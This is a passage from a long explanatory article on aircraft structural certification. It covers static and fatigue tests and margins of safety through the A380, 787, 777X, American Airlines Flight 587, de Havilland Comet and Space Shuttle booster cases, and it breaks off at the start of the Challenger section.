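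At first Garcia expected "essentially no modifications" to production aircraft, whose wings Airbus had refined since building the test set. Within months Airbus decided to add strips to some of the stringers, the lengthwise stiffeners inside the wing. The extra weight for aircraft already built was 30 kilograms, including 14 kilograms of bolts, according to a Flight International article copied in the forum thread *A380 modification because of the test results*. Kingsley-Jones reported for the same magazine that Airbus would machine the extra strength into the parts of later wings.

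Airbus did not plan to break another wing. FlightGlobal reported that Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company, told reporters the static test "will not be redone". Instead, Airbus used the test results to calibrate its model, then used the model to show that the strengthened wing was adequate. An Airbus engineer told Kingsley-Jones that the European Aviation Safety Agency had approved this approach. Ostrower reports that the evidence went to the European and American regulators with the other certification documents.

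### The 787's wing join

Boeing's trouble with the 787 began at a much lower load. In late May 2009, weeks before the planned first flight, strain gauges where the wings meet the body gave readings that did not match the model. Engineers found damage there, and Boeing confirmed to FlightGlobal that small areas of the structure had separated from the wing skin. The 787's wings are carbon-fibre composite, with the stringers and skin bonded into a single piece. Boeing described the area as a few square inches, but Gates reported in *Dreamliner deferred* that there was damage on both sides of the join.

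Boeing's first idea was to fly anyway, within a restricted range of speeds and manoeuvres. This would have made up for the missing strength by reducing the load, as the Air Corps did when it restricted its pilots. But as Boeing did more detailed analysis, it kept narrowing the permitted range until the flights would have been of little use for testing, and on 23 June it postponed the first flight.

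The load at which the damage occurred matters more than the extent of the damage. The Australian news site Crikey, summarising later reporting by Gates, put it just above limit load. Boeing's retest, which recreated the damaging conditions, supports this. It bent the wings 18 feet, according to FlightGlobal, and the wings later bent about 25 feet at 150 per cent of limit load. If bending is roughly proportional to load, 18 feet corresponds to 150 × 18 ÷ 25, or 108 per cent. (By the same calculation, FlightGlobal's figure of 120 to 130 per cent for an earlier test, which bent the wings 17 feet, looks too high. MIT Technology Review describes that test as a limit-load test.) The 787's shortfall was more serious than the A380's, even though no 787 wing snapped. The 787's join was damaged close to the largest load expected in service, whereas the A380's wing broke at a load that the aircraft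 should almost never meet.

Boeing installed new fittings at 34 stringer locations and repeated the limit-load test on 30 November 2009. This time the layers did not separate. Boeing had to validate the structure before the aircraft could fly, and on 10 December it announced that the test results had done so (Boeing, 2009).

The ultimate-load test followed on 28 March 2010. The airframe reached 150 per cent, but Boeing did not yet call the test a success because its engineers still had weeks of data to examine. An airframe that looks intact may have damage inside, as the wing join had shown, and a strain far from its predicted value would have needed an explanation even if nothing had broken. Boeing (2010) declared on 7 April that the aircraft had met every requirement.

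Boeing then eased the wings back down instead of breaking them. According to the Seattle Times article, broken composite wings could release unhealthy fibres into the air. Because of this caution, the test gave only a lower bound on the 787's strength and did not show whether the model could correctly predict where the wings would break.

### The 777X fuselage

The 777X also has composite wings, but its fuselage is aluminium, and the fuselage broke first. On 5 September 2019 the aircraft reached about 99 per cent of the final test load, according to a Boeing statement in the aviation magazine Key.Aero. The Seattle Times article gives 1.48 times limit load, which is 98.7 per cent of the final test load of 1.5 times limit load. The wings had bent more than 28 feet, compared with at most about 9 feet in normal flight.

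Bending the wings up and both ends of the fuselage down put the underside of the fuselage under heavy compression. The skin buckled and ruptured just behind the wheel wells. Boeing had pressurised the cabin to about 10 pounds per square inch, which the test doesn't normally require, and the escaping air made the failure explosive. The skin split partway up the side of the aircraft, and a passenger door blew out and fell to the factory floor.

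Early reports, including Key.Aero's, said that a cargo door had blown out. They named the wrong door, and strengthening the right one would not have addressed the cause, since the pressure pushed it out only after the surrounding structure had given way. The useful result of the test was the location of the first buckle. Reuters' *Boeing 777X fuselage split during September stress test* (2019) reported that Boeing had confirmed the rupture.

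In November 2019, people familiar with the programme expected Boeing to reinforce that part of the fuselage and prove by analysis that the reinforcement was enough. An anonymous FAA engineer told the Seattle Times that a failure so close to the target barely counted as one. That is fair as a judgement of how much load the aircraft could take, because it had withstood the equivalent of 3.7g against a target of 3.75g. But the designers had expected the skin to hold, so they still had to find out why it failed.

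### Proof by analysis and proof by test

The same formula gives a margin of safety for each aircraft. For the 787, it gives only a minimum.

| Test | Highest load ÷ limit load | Margin of safety | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 777, 1995 | 1.54 | 0.03 | Wings |
| A380, 2006 | About 1.45 | −0.03 | Wings, between the engines |
| 787, 2010 | 1.50 | At least 0 | None |
| 777X, 2019 | 1.48 | −0.01 | Skin under the fuselage |

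Under rule 25.307, a negative margin in a test need not lead to another test. In 2014 the FAA replaced the clause that let it demand ultimate-load tests. The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proof of structure*, applies where experience has not shown analysis to be reliable, and requires tests to loads "sufficient to verify structural behavior" up to limit and ultimate load. One commenter objected that a manufacturer could test to 10 per cent of limit load and claim to comply. The FAA replied in *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards* (2014) that the manufacturer must verify the structure up to ultimate load, whatever load the test reaches. This normally means testing to ultimate load, but the agency may accept less if earlier tests support the analysis. The reply answers the objection but leaves much to the regulator's judgment.

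The FAA's guidance bases the amount of testing on how new the structure is. A new kind of structure normally needs tests to both limit and ultimate load. A design similar to one the manufacturer has already tested may need only limited extra testing. For a close derivative, such as a heavier version with thicker parts in the same arrangement, analysis based on the old tests may be enough. A manufacturer can rely on tests alone, but the guidance calls this impractical in most cases, because the rule covers every critical loading condition and one airframe can't go through them all. Most of the proof therefore comes from analysis. But for complex modern structures, the FAA considers finite element models reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them.

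This makes the comparison with predictions at least as important as the breaking load. Under the guidance, manufacturers should investigate any disagreement between results and analysis, even if nothing failed early. If something did fail below ultimate load, whether they need another test depends on how well they understand the failure and how far the test validates the analysis. By this standard, a wing that breaks at 1.45 times limit load when the model predicted 1.5 may be better evidence than one that unexpectedly survives to 1.6 and whose extra strength nobody can explain.

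A model's correct prediction of a failure is stronger evidence for the model than a match obtained afterwards, because engineers can adjust a model to fit a failure they have already seen. Harris (2019), in *The assessment of Smarter Testing for credibility and maturity*, lists such a prediction among the steps by which virtual testing gained credibility at Airbus. Harris, a test expert at the company, describes a pyramid of physical tests with small samples of material at the bottom, then panels and larger components, and a full aircraft at the top. Airbus wants to replace much of the upper part with simulation and certify structures mainly through virtual tests. The remaining physical tests would serve chiefly to check the simulation.

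### From one airframe to a fleet

Passengers fly in copies of the tested aircraft, which vary in strength. Suppose the strength of individual 777s varied around 1.54 times limit load with a standard deviation of 3 per cent. About one in five would break below 1.5, though practically none would break near limit load. The real spread may be smaller, but a single test can't measure it or show whether the tested aircraft was typical.

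Rule 25.307 requires a correction for material variation when a manufacturer relies on tests alone for a part that carries flight loads and no other part could take over its load. For metals, the FAA accepts a factor of 1.15, so the part must hold 1.5 × 1.15 = 1.725 times limit load. Heat and cold also affect the strength of composites. *Virtual Full Scale Static Test of a Civil Tilt Rotor Composite Wing* lists factors of 1.146 for hot conditions, 1.10 for cold and 1.10 for variation in manufacturing, alongside the usual 1.5.

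The test airframe is also new, so manufacturers check the effect of repeated loads in separate fatigue tests. Boeing's fatigue tests of the 787 took five years.

The rig also doesn't check whether the limit load is right, since it applies whatever load the engineers have calculated. Ground tests can help check this indirectly. *Static testing of a A400M complete structure* reports that engineers loaded a complete airframe of the A400M, a military transport, before its first flight, partly to calibrate the sensors that would measure loads in flight. The sensors let them compare the calculated loads with real ones, but only in the manoeuvres that test pilots flew.

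## American Airlines Flight 587: a tail that met its margin and still broke

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, lost its tail fin while climbing away from New York. All 260 people aboard died, along with five people on the ground. The fin broke off after a pilot flew a manoeuvre that engineers had left out of their load calculations. It had passed its static strength test by a wide margin, but a static test can't reveal that kind of omission.

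### From wake turbulence to separation

The fin, or vertical stabilizer, keeps an aircraft pointing in the direction it is travelling. The rudder, a hinged panel along the fin's rear edge, swings the nose left or right. Sideslip is the angle between the nose and the direction of travel. As it grows, the air pushes harder on the side of the fin.

Flight 587 took off for Santo Domingo about 1 minute 40 seconds after a Boeing 747. Large aircraft leave swirling air, called wake turbulence, behind them, and the A300 flew into the 747's wake twice. The first encounter was mild, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004). The second came 15 seconds later, at 9:15:51, when the aircraft was banked 23 degrees to the left at about 240 knots.

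The first officer, who was flying, turned the control wheel sharply to the right and pushed the right rudder pedal. He then pushed left, right, left and right again. Each reversal came while the aircraft was still swinging from the one before, and the swings grew. Sideslip reached an early peak of about 5 degrees, then 7 degrees at 9:15:56.8. It was between 11 and 12 degrees at 9:15:58.4, when the fin's right rear attachment broke and the fin came away, six and a half seconds after his first pedal push. The aircraft hit the ground about 17 seconds later.

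The NTSB attributed the load on the fin to the pedal inputs, and found that the first input had not been needed to control the aircraft. The wake itself added little to the load.

### The load that broke the fin

Air pushing on the side of a fin bends it at its root, where it joins the fuselage. Engineers measure this bending in newton-metres (Nm), force multiplied by distance. The largest bending that Airbus expected in service came from a sideways gust:

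limit load = 861,650 Nm

ultimate load = 1.5 × 861,650 = 1,292,475 Nm

When the fin broke, the bending moment on it was between 1.58 and 1.84 million Nm, which is 1.83 to 2.14 times limit load, or 22 to 42 per cent above ultimate load. The range is wide partly because the flight recorder stored a smoothed version of the rudder's position only twice a second, so investigators had to reconstruct the true angles. *Structural Analysis for the American Airlines Flight 587 Accident Investigation*, a study by Young, Lovejoy and colleagues on NASA's team, puts the load at no less than 1.92 times limit load.

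In 1986, Airbus had loaded a structurally identical fin until it broke, at 1,677,700 Nm. It had first kept the fin hot and damp for three weeks, because heat and moisture can weaken carbon-fibre composites. The A300-600's requirement was 1,292,475 Nm, so the fin's margin of safety was 1,677,700 ÷ 1,292,475 − 1, or about 0.30, ten times the margin of the Boeing 777's wings. The accident load was in the same range as the load that had broken the test fin.

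Investigators looked for a defect that might have made the accident fin weaker than the test fin. They found no fatigue cracks, and the material matched its specification closely. The factory had repaired a flaw near one of the other attachments before delivery, but the repair played no part in the failure. The NTSB concluded that the fin had performed consistently with its design and certification.

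### Testing the attachment lugs

Six main fittings hold the fin to the fuselage. Each ends in a lug, a thick carbon-fibre tab with a hole for a steel pin. Computer models from NASA and Airbus indicated that the right rear lug failed first, and that the other fittings then broke one after another with no further increase in load.

Nobody had tested a lug under the combination of forces in the accident, so the NTSB commissioned three tests at an Airbus plant in Hamburg in 2003 and 2004. The first used a fitting from a manufacturing test panel. The other two used fittings from an A300-600 that had survived a similar overload in 1997, and both had damage that was invisible from outside. At room temperature, the force on a rear lug is 475 kN at limit load and 712 kN at ultimate load.

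| Lug tested | Force | Force ÷ limit-load force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflown panel | 907 kN | 1.91 | Visible cracks; test stopped |
| 1997 aircraft, left | 893 kN | 1.88 | Broke |
| 1997 aircraft, right | 953 kN | 2.01 | Serious damage; broke at 1,093 kN when reloaded |

All three failed where and how the models had predicted, with fractures like those in the wreckage. Two estimates of the force on the accident lug, 804 and 944 kN, lie on either side of the first two results. The fittings came from different aircraft, and one pair had years of service and hidden damage, yet all held well over ultimate load. This is some evidence that strength is consistent between aircraft, which testing a single airframe can't show.

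The load a lug could carry depended on the direction of the force. In 1985 Airbus tested a separate fitting by pulling it only in its own plane, and the lug broke at 1,036 kN. In a test of the full fin a year later, the lug also had to resist sideways force and bending, and it broke at 905 kN. Airbus had based the lug's permitted strength on results of the second, lower kind. Because the fin was tested off the aircraft, Young and colleagues checked whether the 1986 rig had loaded the lugs realistically. They found no significant deficiency in Airbus's methods.

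### A rule with one rudder input

Designers had calculated the fin's load from a list of gusts, engine failures and manoeuvres. In the rudder manoeuvre, which came from rule 25.351, a pilot in straight flight pushes the rudder fully to one side and holds it there. The nose swings out to an "overswing" angle, about 1.5 to 1.6 times the angle at which it settles. Once it has settled, the pilot returns the rudder to neutral. The rule did not include returning the rudder at the overswing, or pushing it the other way.

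The timing matters because of how the forces combine. While the pilot holds the rudder over, the force from the rudder and the force from the sideslip push the fin in opposite directions and partly cancel. Call the rudder force R and the force at the settled sideslip S. If force rises in proportion to sideslip, the fin carries roughly:

- S − R with the rudder held and the nose settled
- S when the rudder then returns to neutral
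- 1.5S if the rudder returns to neutral at the overswing
- 1.5S + R if the pilot reverses the rudder at the overswing

A reversal also begins the next swing from an aircraft that is already pointing well to one side, so the next overswing is larger.

At the NTSB's public hearing, an Airbus loads specialist said that returning the rudder to neutral at the overswing, or reversing it fully once, would produce loads only "a little bit higher" than those under the rule. That may be true of the fin's requirements as a whole, because the gust case already required the rear fittings to carry more load than the rudder case did. But it is a poor guide to the loads from four reversals. An FAA engineer testified that repeated inputs at the right frequency could build up the sideslip until it overloaded the aircraft.

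The same engineer said that nothing since 1953 had led the agency to think the design loads for fins were inadequate. Regulators regarded alternating full rudder as an extreme manoeuvre, and airline pilots rarely need much rudder at speed. Pilots use the rudder mainly to line up with the runway in a crosswind or to keep straight after an engine fails. Whether regulators counted a load as "expected in service" therefore depended on how they believed pilots would use the rudder.

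### Why a pilot might reverse the rudder

That belief was more dangerous on the A300-600 than on the older A300B2 and B4. Moving the rudder through its full 30 degrees at high speed would be dangerous on any of them, so a limiter reduces the available angle as the aircraft accelerates, to 9.3 degrees at 250 knots. The B2 and B4 did this by changing the ratio between pedal and rudder, so reaching the available limit always took 4 inches of pedal travel and 125 pounds of force. On the A300-600, Airbus used a movable stop that shortened the pedal's travel, because the mechanism was simpler and its failures less severe. Airbus also reduced the force needed to push the pedals, to match the lighter roll controls that pilots had asked for.

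At 250 knots, full rudder on the A300-600 took 1.2 inches of pedal travel and 32 pounds of force. The pedal didn't move until the force reached 22 pounds, so a pilot needed only 10 more pounds to go from no rudder to full rudder. Above 22 pounds, each additional pound moved the rudder about ten times as far as on the older model. The limiter reduced the load from any one input but made it easier to apply full rudder by accident.

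Airbus's service records suggest that the controls mattered. The A300-600 and A310, which had the same pedal characteristics, had six events in about 16 million flight hours in which pilots used the rudder pedals and the fin exceeded limit load. The company's other models flew nearly 53 million hours without one. Pedal sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, because the A330 and A340 had pedals that were almost as sensitive and flew ten million hours without such an event.

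Pilots also had reasons to think reversals were safe. According to an FAA handbook, "any combination of flight control usage" should not cause excessive loads below the design manoeuvring speed. American Airlines' manager of standards for its A300 fleet testified that he had believed this applied to alternating full rudder inputs, and that pilots generally expected the limiter to protect the structure. They would have expected a warning if it could not. American hadn't taught its pilots that pedal travel decreased as airspeed rose.

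Airbus's witnesses emphasized how pilots should fly. The company's head of training for North American customers said that the rudder was not a primary control for rolling the aircraft unless the normal roll controls had failed. American's upset-recovery programme went further, encouraging pilots to use some rudder to help level the wings. In one of its simulator exercises, an aircraft rolled past 90 degrees after taking off behind a 747. The NTSB knew of no large airliner that had lost control that way. A captain recalled that the first officer of Flight 587 had pumped the rudder pedals in another aircraft's wake in 1997 and, when challenged, had said he was following the upset-recovery programme. The captain disagreed with his interpretation of the programme.

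Using rudder to roll an airliner is also confusing because the rudder first swings the nose, and the aircraft rolls only as sideslip develops. A pilot who sees no roll may push harder, then find the aircraft rolling too far and push the other way while the first input is still taking effect.

The NTSB gave the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" inputs as the cause of the loads, and listed both the rudder system and American's training as contributing factors. Airbus and American could each be partly right about who was at fault. American's evidence is more useful for setting a limit load, because the fin has to withstand the inputs pilots actually make, including those based on a mistaken belief.

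### Overloads that aircraft survived

Two earlier incidents had revealed the omission. In 1991, an A310 of the German airline Interflug stalled repeatedly near Moscow, and its pilots' alternating rudder inputs loaded the fin to 1.55 times limit load. In 1997, another American Airlines A300-600, Flight 903, stalled near Florida, and its fin load reached at least 1.53 times limit load. Both loads exceeded ultimate load, but both aircraft landed. The FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022) states that they avoided an accident like Flight 587's only because their fins were stronger than the rules required.

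Airbus noted in an internal memorandum in June 1997 that parts of Flight 903's aircraft, including the fin, might have reached ultimate load. It asked for a close inspection, American reported no damage to the fin, and the aircraft went back into service. In March 2002, a more thorough inspection found that layers of composite had separated at the right rear fitting, in a spot that inspectors can see only after removing the pin. This was the aircraft whose lugs went to Hamburg. Airbus calculated the loads in both events in detail only after Flight 587. The fins' extra strength saved two aircraft, but it probably also led people to see the events as near misses rather than as evidence of a faulty load case.

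The benefit of spare strength is clearer in the case of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP that reached about 5g over the Pacific in 1985. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the aircraft weighed only about 440,000 pounds at the time, and its wings were left permanently bent upward by two to three inches at the tips, within Boeing's tolerances. Air loads tore large pieces from both sides of the horizontal tail, including 10 to 11 feet of the left side. The crew still landed at San Francisco, with two of the 274 people aboard seriously injured. Strong wings kept the aircraft from breaking up, but it also needed enough of its tail to keep flying, which a margin on the wings does not measure.

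### Rule 25.353

Raising the factor of safety from 1.5 to 2.14 would have covered the upper estimate of the load on Flight 587's tail. Applying that factor throughout an airframe would make the structure about 24 per cent heavier, according to Zipay and colleagues' weight formula. Most of the added weight would be in places that rudder reversals hardly load.

The FAA added a manoeuvre to the design requirements without changing the safety factor. Rule 25.353, published on 22 November 2022 and in force since 23 January 2023, requires designers to assume that a pilot pushes the rudder pedal fully to one side, reverses it fully at each of the first three overswings, and returns it to neutral at the last. The aircraft must withstand this at any speed from the lowest at which it remains controllable with an engine out up to its design cruising speed.

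The number of reversals came from an advisory group of manufacturers and other specialists. Their data showed that sideslip, and with it the load, grows little after the third reversal, so the load case has a natural upper limit that a case with one reversal would have lacked.

Because such sequences are rare, the rule treats the resulting load as an ultimate load, without the factor of 1.5. Suppose three reversals put 150 kN on a fitting. If this were a limit load, the fitting would need a strength of 225 kN. Under rule 25.353, 150 kN is enough, and the fitting may bend permanently as long as the aircraft can still fly and land safely. A fin that only just complied would have no margin for an error in the calculation. If the rule had prescribed the bending moment on Flight 587, the aircraft's fin might have passed or failed, because the test fin broke at 1.68 million Nm and the estimated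 moment in the accident was between 1.58 and 1.84 million Nm.

Airbus and Textron Aviation, which makes business jets, wanted the rule to cover only one reversal. They argued that reversals were rare, that the rule might add weight, and that better training would do more good. The FAA replied that training had already been tried. Many pilots in a survey it sponsored in 2006 did not know that they should avoid reversals, even after specific instruction. In 2008, four reversals on an Air Canada flight took the load 29 per cent past the limit, despite the warnings that followed Flight 587. Airbus also proposed letting manufacturers comply by installing an alarm for improper rudder use. The FAA rejected this because startled pilots might not react to the alarm properly.

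As for added weight, the agency expected most manufacturers to comply through software that restricts how the rudder responds to the pedals. It estimated the cost at about $300,000 for each new large model. The new requirement is written as a test of strength, but a manufacturer can meet it by reducing the load. The NTSB had recommended limiting the sensitivity of the pedals directly, which the requirement does not do.

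The rule covers airliners and business jets whose rudders have hydraulic or electric power. Europe's regulator, EASA, adopted a similar rule in 2018 that also covers aircraft whose rudders are moved by the pilot's strength alone. The FAA left those aircraft out because it had found no case of full reversals on them and because strengthening their fins would cost much more. The American rule applies to designs submitted for approval after it took effect, and to some modified versions of older ones. It does not require changes to A300-600s already in service.

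## The de Havilland Comet: spare strength that did not reveal metal fatigue

Two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1954 at ordinary cabin pressure, unlike Flight 587, whose fin broke under a load well above any in its design rules. The Comet's designers had foreseen this pressure and tested the cabin's strength at twice that level. The cabins were strong enough when new, but metal fatigue had cracked them over about a thousand flights.

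### How repeated loads break metal

A metal part can break under a load repeated many times, even though it could hold a much larger steady load. Engineers call this fatigue. A crack starts where the stress (force per unit of area inside the metal) is high, typically at the edge of a hole, and grows slightly each time the load is applied. The growing crack weakens the part until an ordinary load breaks it.

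Engineers often predict the growth with a formula that Paris and Erdogan published in 1963:

growth per cycle = A × (S × √(πa))^m

S is the rise in stress per cycle, a is the length of the crack, and A and m are constants for the material. *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (Withey, 2019) used test records from the 1950s to estimate m at 5 for the Comet's aluminium skin. With that exponent, 10 per cent more stress makes a crack grow about 1.6 times as fast, and a crack that has doubled in length grows nearly six times as fast. Most of a part's life therefore passes while the crack is tiny. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) found that a crack in a Comet cabin was about 90 per cent of the way through its life by the time it was a quarter of an inch long.

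Early aircraft builders could mostly ignore fatigue because, as James (2014) points out, wood can survive about a million load cycles at 70 to 80 per cent of its breaking strength. With a safety factor of 1.5, the limit load is only 67 per cent of the required strength, so a wooden part that was strong enough would usually have had enough fatigue life too. Metal aircraft did not have this protection. According to *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016), manufacturers developed stronger materials between 1940 and 1955, but the materials' fatigue resistance did not improve to match.

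### A cabin stronger than the rules required

In May 1952 the Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a greater pressure difference between inside and outside. The working pressure difference, P, was 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), about 50 per cent more than was usual. De Havilland set its own requirements well above the official ones, as the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) records.

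| | British rules | De Havilland |
|---|---|---|
| Proof pressure, with no permanent deformation | 1⅓P = 11 psi | 2P = 16.5 psi |
| Design pressure, at which the material may reach its breaking strength | 2P = 16.5 psi | 2½P = 20.6 psi |

On paper, the margin of safety against bursting was 2.5 ÷ 2 − 1, or 0.25, and tests supported part of this. Two sections of cabin survived 2P, and a panel with a window held nearly 20 psi. However, stiff bulkheads closed the ends of the test sections, and the panel sat on a rigid steel box, so neither test loaded the skin quite as it would be loaded in a complete cabin.

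De Havilland wanted the extra strength partly to guard against fatigue. Its engineers and Britain's Air Registration Board believed that a cabin that survived 2P undamaged would not fail from repeated loading at P. They had no separate measure of fatigue life at that stage and used strength in its place.

### Eighteen thousand cycles

By mid-1952 engineers had begun to doubt this reasoning, and in June 1953 the Board proposed a direct test of 15,000 loadings at 1¼P. De Havilland reused the front cabin section from its strength tests, which had already been loaded to 2P twice, to lesser overloads many times, and to slightly over P about 2,000 times. Engineers then loaded the section to P about 16,000 more times, until a fatigue crack at the corner of a window ended the test in September.

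The court of inquiry put the total at 18,000 cycles. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* gives 16,000, probably because it leaves out the earlier 2,000. Either figure was well above the 10,000 flights de Havilland wanted from the aircraft, and by July no Comet had made more than about 800. De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, knew that the earlier overloads might have lengthened the section's life, but he thought the result was high enough to allow for that.

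Even an untouched specimen would have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because structures built to the same drawings can have very different fatigue lives. Engineers call this variation scatter. At high stress, the longest life is at least nine times the shortest, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report. If de Havilland had happened to test one of the best cabins, the worst might have lasted only 2,000 flights.

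### Two accidents and a water tank

On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near the Italian island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation, suspended its Comet services. A committee looked for possible causes, including fatigue of the wings, and ordered dozens of checks and modifications. But de Havilland's designers thought the 18,000 cycles had removed any doubt about the cabin. Comets returned to service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples after 900 pressurised flights, killing all 21 people aboard.

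Both cabins had recently passed a strength test at 11 psi, a third more than their working pressure. Engineers tested G-ALYP in November 1953, after a door repair, and G-ALYY in February 1954. Each cabin burst in normal flight within about two months of its test. Judging by its average flight length, G-ALYP made only about 170 flights after the test.

Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then ordered a fatigue test of a complete cabin. His staff put another Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank, filled both cabin and tank with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. Water barely compresses, so a burst would be mild, whereas a burst with air would have been like a 500-pound bomb going off. Rams flexed the wings to imitate gusts, and about every thousand cycles the engineers raised the pressure to 11 psi.

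G-ALYU had made 1,231 pressurised flights before the test. It failed at a total of 3,057 cycles, during one of the 11 psi loadings, when a crack ran from the corner of an escape hatch. The court thought a few more cycles at working pressure would have had the same result.

| Cabin | Highest earlier pressure | Cycles to failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 2P | About 18,000 |
| G-ALYU, in the tank | 1⅓P | 3,057 |
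| G-ALYP, Elba | 1⅓P | 1,290 |
| G-ALYY, Naples | 1⅓P | 900 |

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not convinced that fatigue was the cause, because he thought it unlikely that two aircraft would both fail at about 1,000 flights if a typical life was 3,000. But he couldn't suggest another cause, and the wreckage of G-ALYP supported fatigue. A fishing boat had recovered a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside an aerial window, where the cabin had first split. The case for fatigue in G-ALYY rests mostly on its similarity to G-ALYP, because its wreckage lay too deep to recover.

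Withey later calculated a life of 1,272 cycles for G-ALYP, against the actual 1,290. This shows that fatigue is enough to explain the failure, but the close match must be partly luck. The predicted life varies inversely with the fifth power of the stress, so a 5 per cent error in the stress would change it by more than a fifth.

### How the overload lengthened the specimen's life

After the tank failure, engineers measured strain near the window corners and estimated that the stress at the edge of the skin was 43,000 psi at working pressure. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 psi, but that was an average over two or three inches. The company doubted the new figure because the stress would then have been 86,000 psi at twice the working pressure. The test section had survived that pressure, although the alloy breaks at about 65,000 psi.

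The explanation is that the metal at the corner yielded. A simplified calculation shows how this affected later loadings. Suppose the skin is elastic up to 45,000 psi, about the minimum in the specification that Atkinson and colleagues reproduce, and then stretches with no further rise in stress.

1. At 2P, the corner reaches 45,000 psi and stretches permanently, while the skin around it carries the rest of the load.
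2. When the pressure is released, the surrounding skin springs back and squeezes the stretched corner. The stress there falls by the full 86,000 psi, which leaves it in compression at 41,000 psi.
3. The next loading to P adds 43,000 psi, so the corner is in tension at only 2,000 psi.

In a new cabin, the same corner would go from zero to 43,000 psi of tension on every flight. The stress in the overloaded corner rises by the same amount, but compression holds any crack shut for nearly all of the cycle. Real metal hardens as it stretches, so the benefit would have been smaller than calculated. By the same calculation, a test to 1⅓P would leave 31,000 psi of tension at working pressure, so the production aircraft gained much less from their 11 psi tests.

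The overload probably had other effects too. Withey thinks it deformed existing cracks in a way that made them less harmful, and the FAA emphasises cold-working, which changes the metal itself.

The court called the overload "at any rate a partial explanation" of the long test life, and a later experiment suggests how much it contributed. Atkinson and colleagues put another cabin, G-ALYR, through pressure cycles without loading the wings. Its first crack became critical at about 6,000 cycles, twice the life of G-ALYU. De Havilland's section, also tested without wing loads, lasted three times as long as G-ALYR. The overload, the nearby bulkhead and ordinary scatter could all have contributed to this threefold difference.

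### One cabin, two margins

The margin formula can be applied to fatigue by putting flights in place of force:

margin against bursting = 2.5P ÷ 2P − 1 = 0.25

margin against fatigue = 1,290 ÷ 10,000 − 1 = −0.87

The same cabin had a quarter more strength than the rules required and, in G-ALYP, about an eighth of the life its makers intended. A margin applies to one failure mode, so a structure can have a large margin against overload and none against fatigue. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because fatigue life is so sensitive to stress. By Withey's exponent, cutting the stress by about a third would have extended G-ALYP's life to 10,000 flights, though with no allowance for scatter in fatigue life.

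Thicker skin would have helped the Comet because it lowers the stress everywhere, but local reinforcement can do harm. De Havilland had strengthened the window corners with riveted frames, and every fatigue crack in G-ALYR began at a rivet hole. The square windows that popular accounts blame did raise the stress at their corners, but a later model with rounded windows also cracked from its rivet holes, as the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows.

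The problem also arose without a misleading fatigue test. The US Air Force accepted the Boeing B-47 bomber after a static test in 1950, without a fatigue test. In March and April 1958 it lost four B-47s to fatigue, two of them after fewer than 1,300 flying hours. Wanhill and colleagues report that engineers then inspected and reworked more than 1,600 aircraft in an emergency programme.

### Retirement, alternative load paths and inspection

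De Havilland promised to use thicker skin and redesign the windows. The Air Registration Board decided to require at least two test airframes for each new type, one for strength and one for fatigue. From July 1956, British rules required the fatigue test to use a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests. The main structure of de Havilland's later Trident airliner completed 40,000 simulated flights with no sign of fatigue, according to *Research and Testing* (1963).

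Such a test can set a safe life, the number of flights after which an operator must retire a part, cracked or not. De Havilland was already using this principle when it set its target of 10,000 flights. Safe lives are expensive when fatigue life varies widely between aircraft, because the limit has to protect the weakest ones. If G-ALYU was one of the best Comets, dividing its 3,057 cycles by nine gives a safe life of about 340 flights, and most of the cabins retired at that age would have been sound.

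In the late 1950s, airliner designers therefore turned to fail-safe structures, which have more than one load path. If one member breaks, its neighbours must carry the load until somebody finds the damage. This depends on the neighbours being in good condition, but parts of the same age under the same loads tend to crack at around the same time.

Damage tolerance adds planned inspections. Engineers assume the structure contains flaws from its first day, calculate how fast they will grow, and schedule inspections to find each crack while the structure can still carry its required load. To do this, they have to know how much strength a cracked part retains. The US Air Force adopted the approach after an F-111 lost a wing in 1969 to a crack that grew from an undetected flaw in the metal. It entered civil certification rules in 1978, according to TU Delft's *Design philosophies*.

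The first crack in the Comet G-ALYR was 0.2 inches long when inspectors saw it, and 794 cycles later it was about to spread rapidly. Cracks grew about four times as fast in G-ALYU, whose wings were also loaded. At that rate, an airline would have had about 200 flights to find such a crack, and would have had to inspect every window corner about every 100 flights to get two chances. The laboratory inspectors had stripped the paint and knew where to look, but they still missed one crack until it was 3.4 inches long.

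In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage in flight. Many small cracks had formed along the same riveted joints, which had also corroded. Boeing had advised the airline to inspect those joints, but the airline had not done the required inspection.

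## The Space Shuttle: a safety factor claimed from damage

After each Space Shuttle launch, ships recovered the two solid rocket boosters from the sea, and engineers took the joints apart to inspect them. From 1981, some of the rubber seals came back partly burnt. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the booster motors, kept flying, in part because each burnt seal still had some rubber left. Officials described the remaining rubber as a safety factor.

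On 28 January 1986, the Shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, in *The Cause of the Accident*, traced the loss to failed seals in a joint between the two lower segments of the right booster.

### What the O-rings had to do

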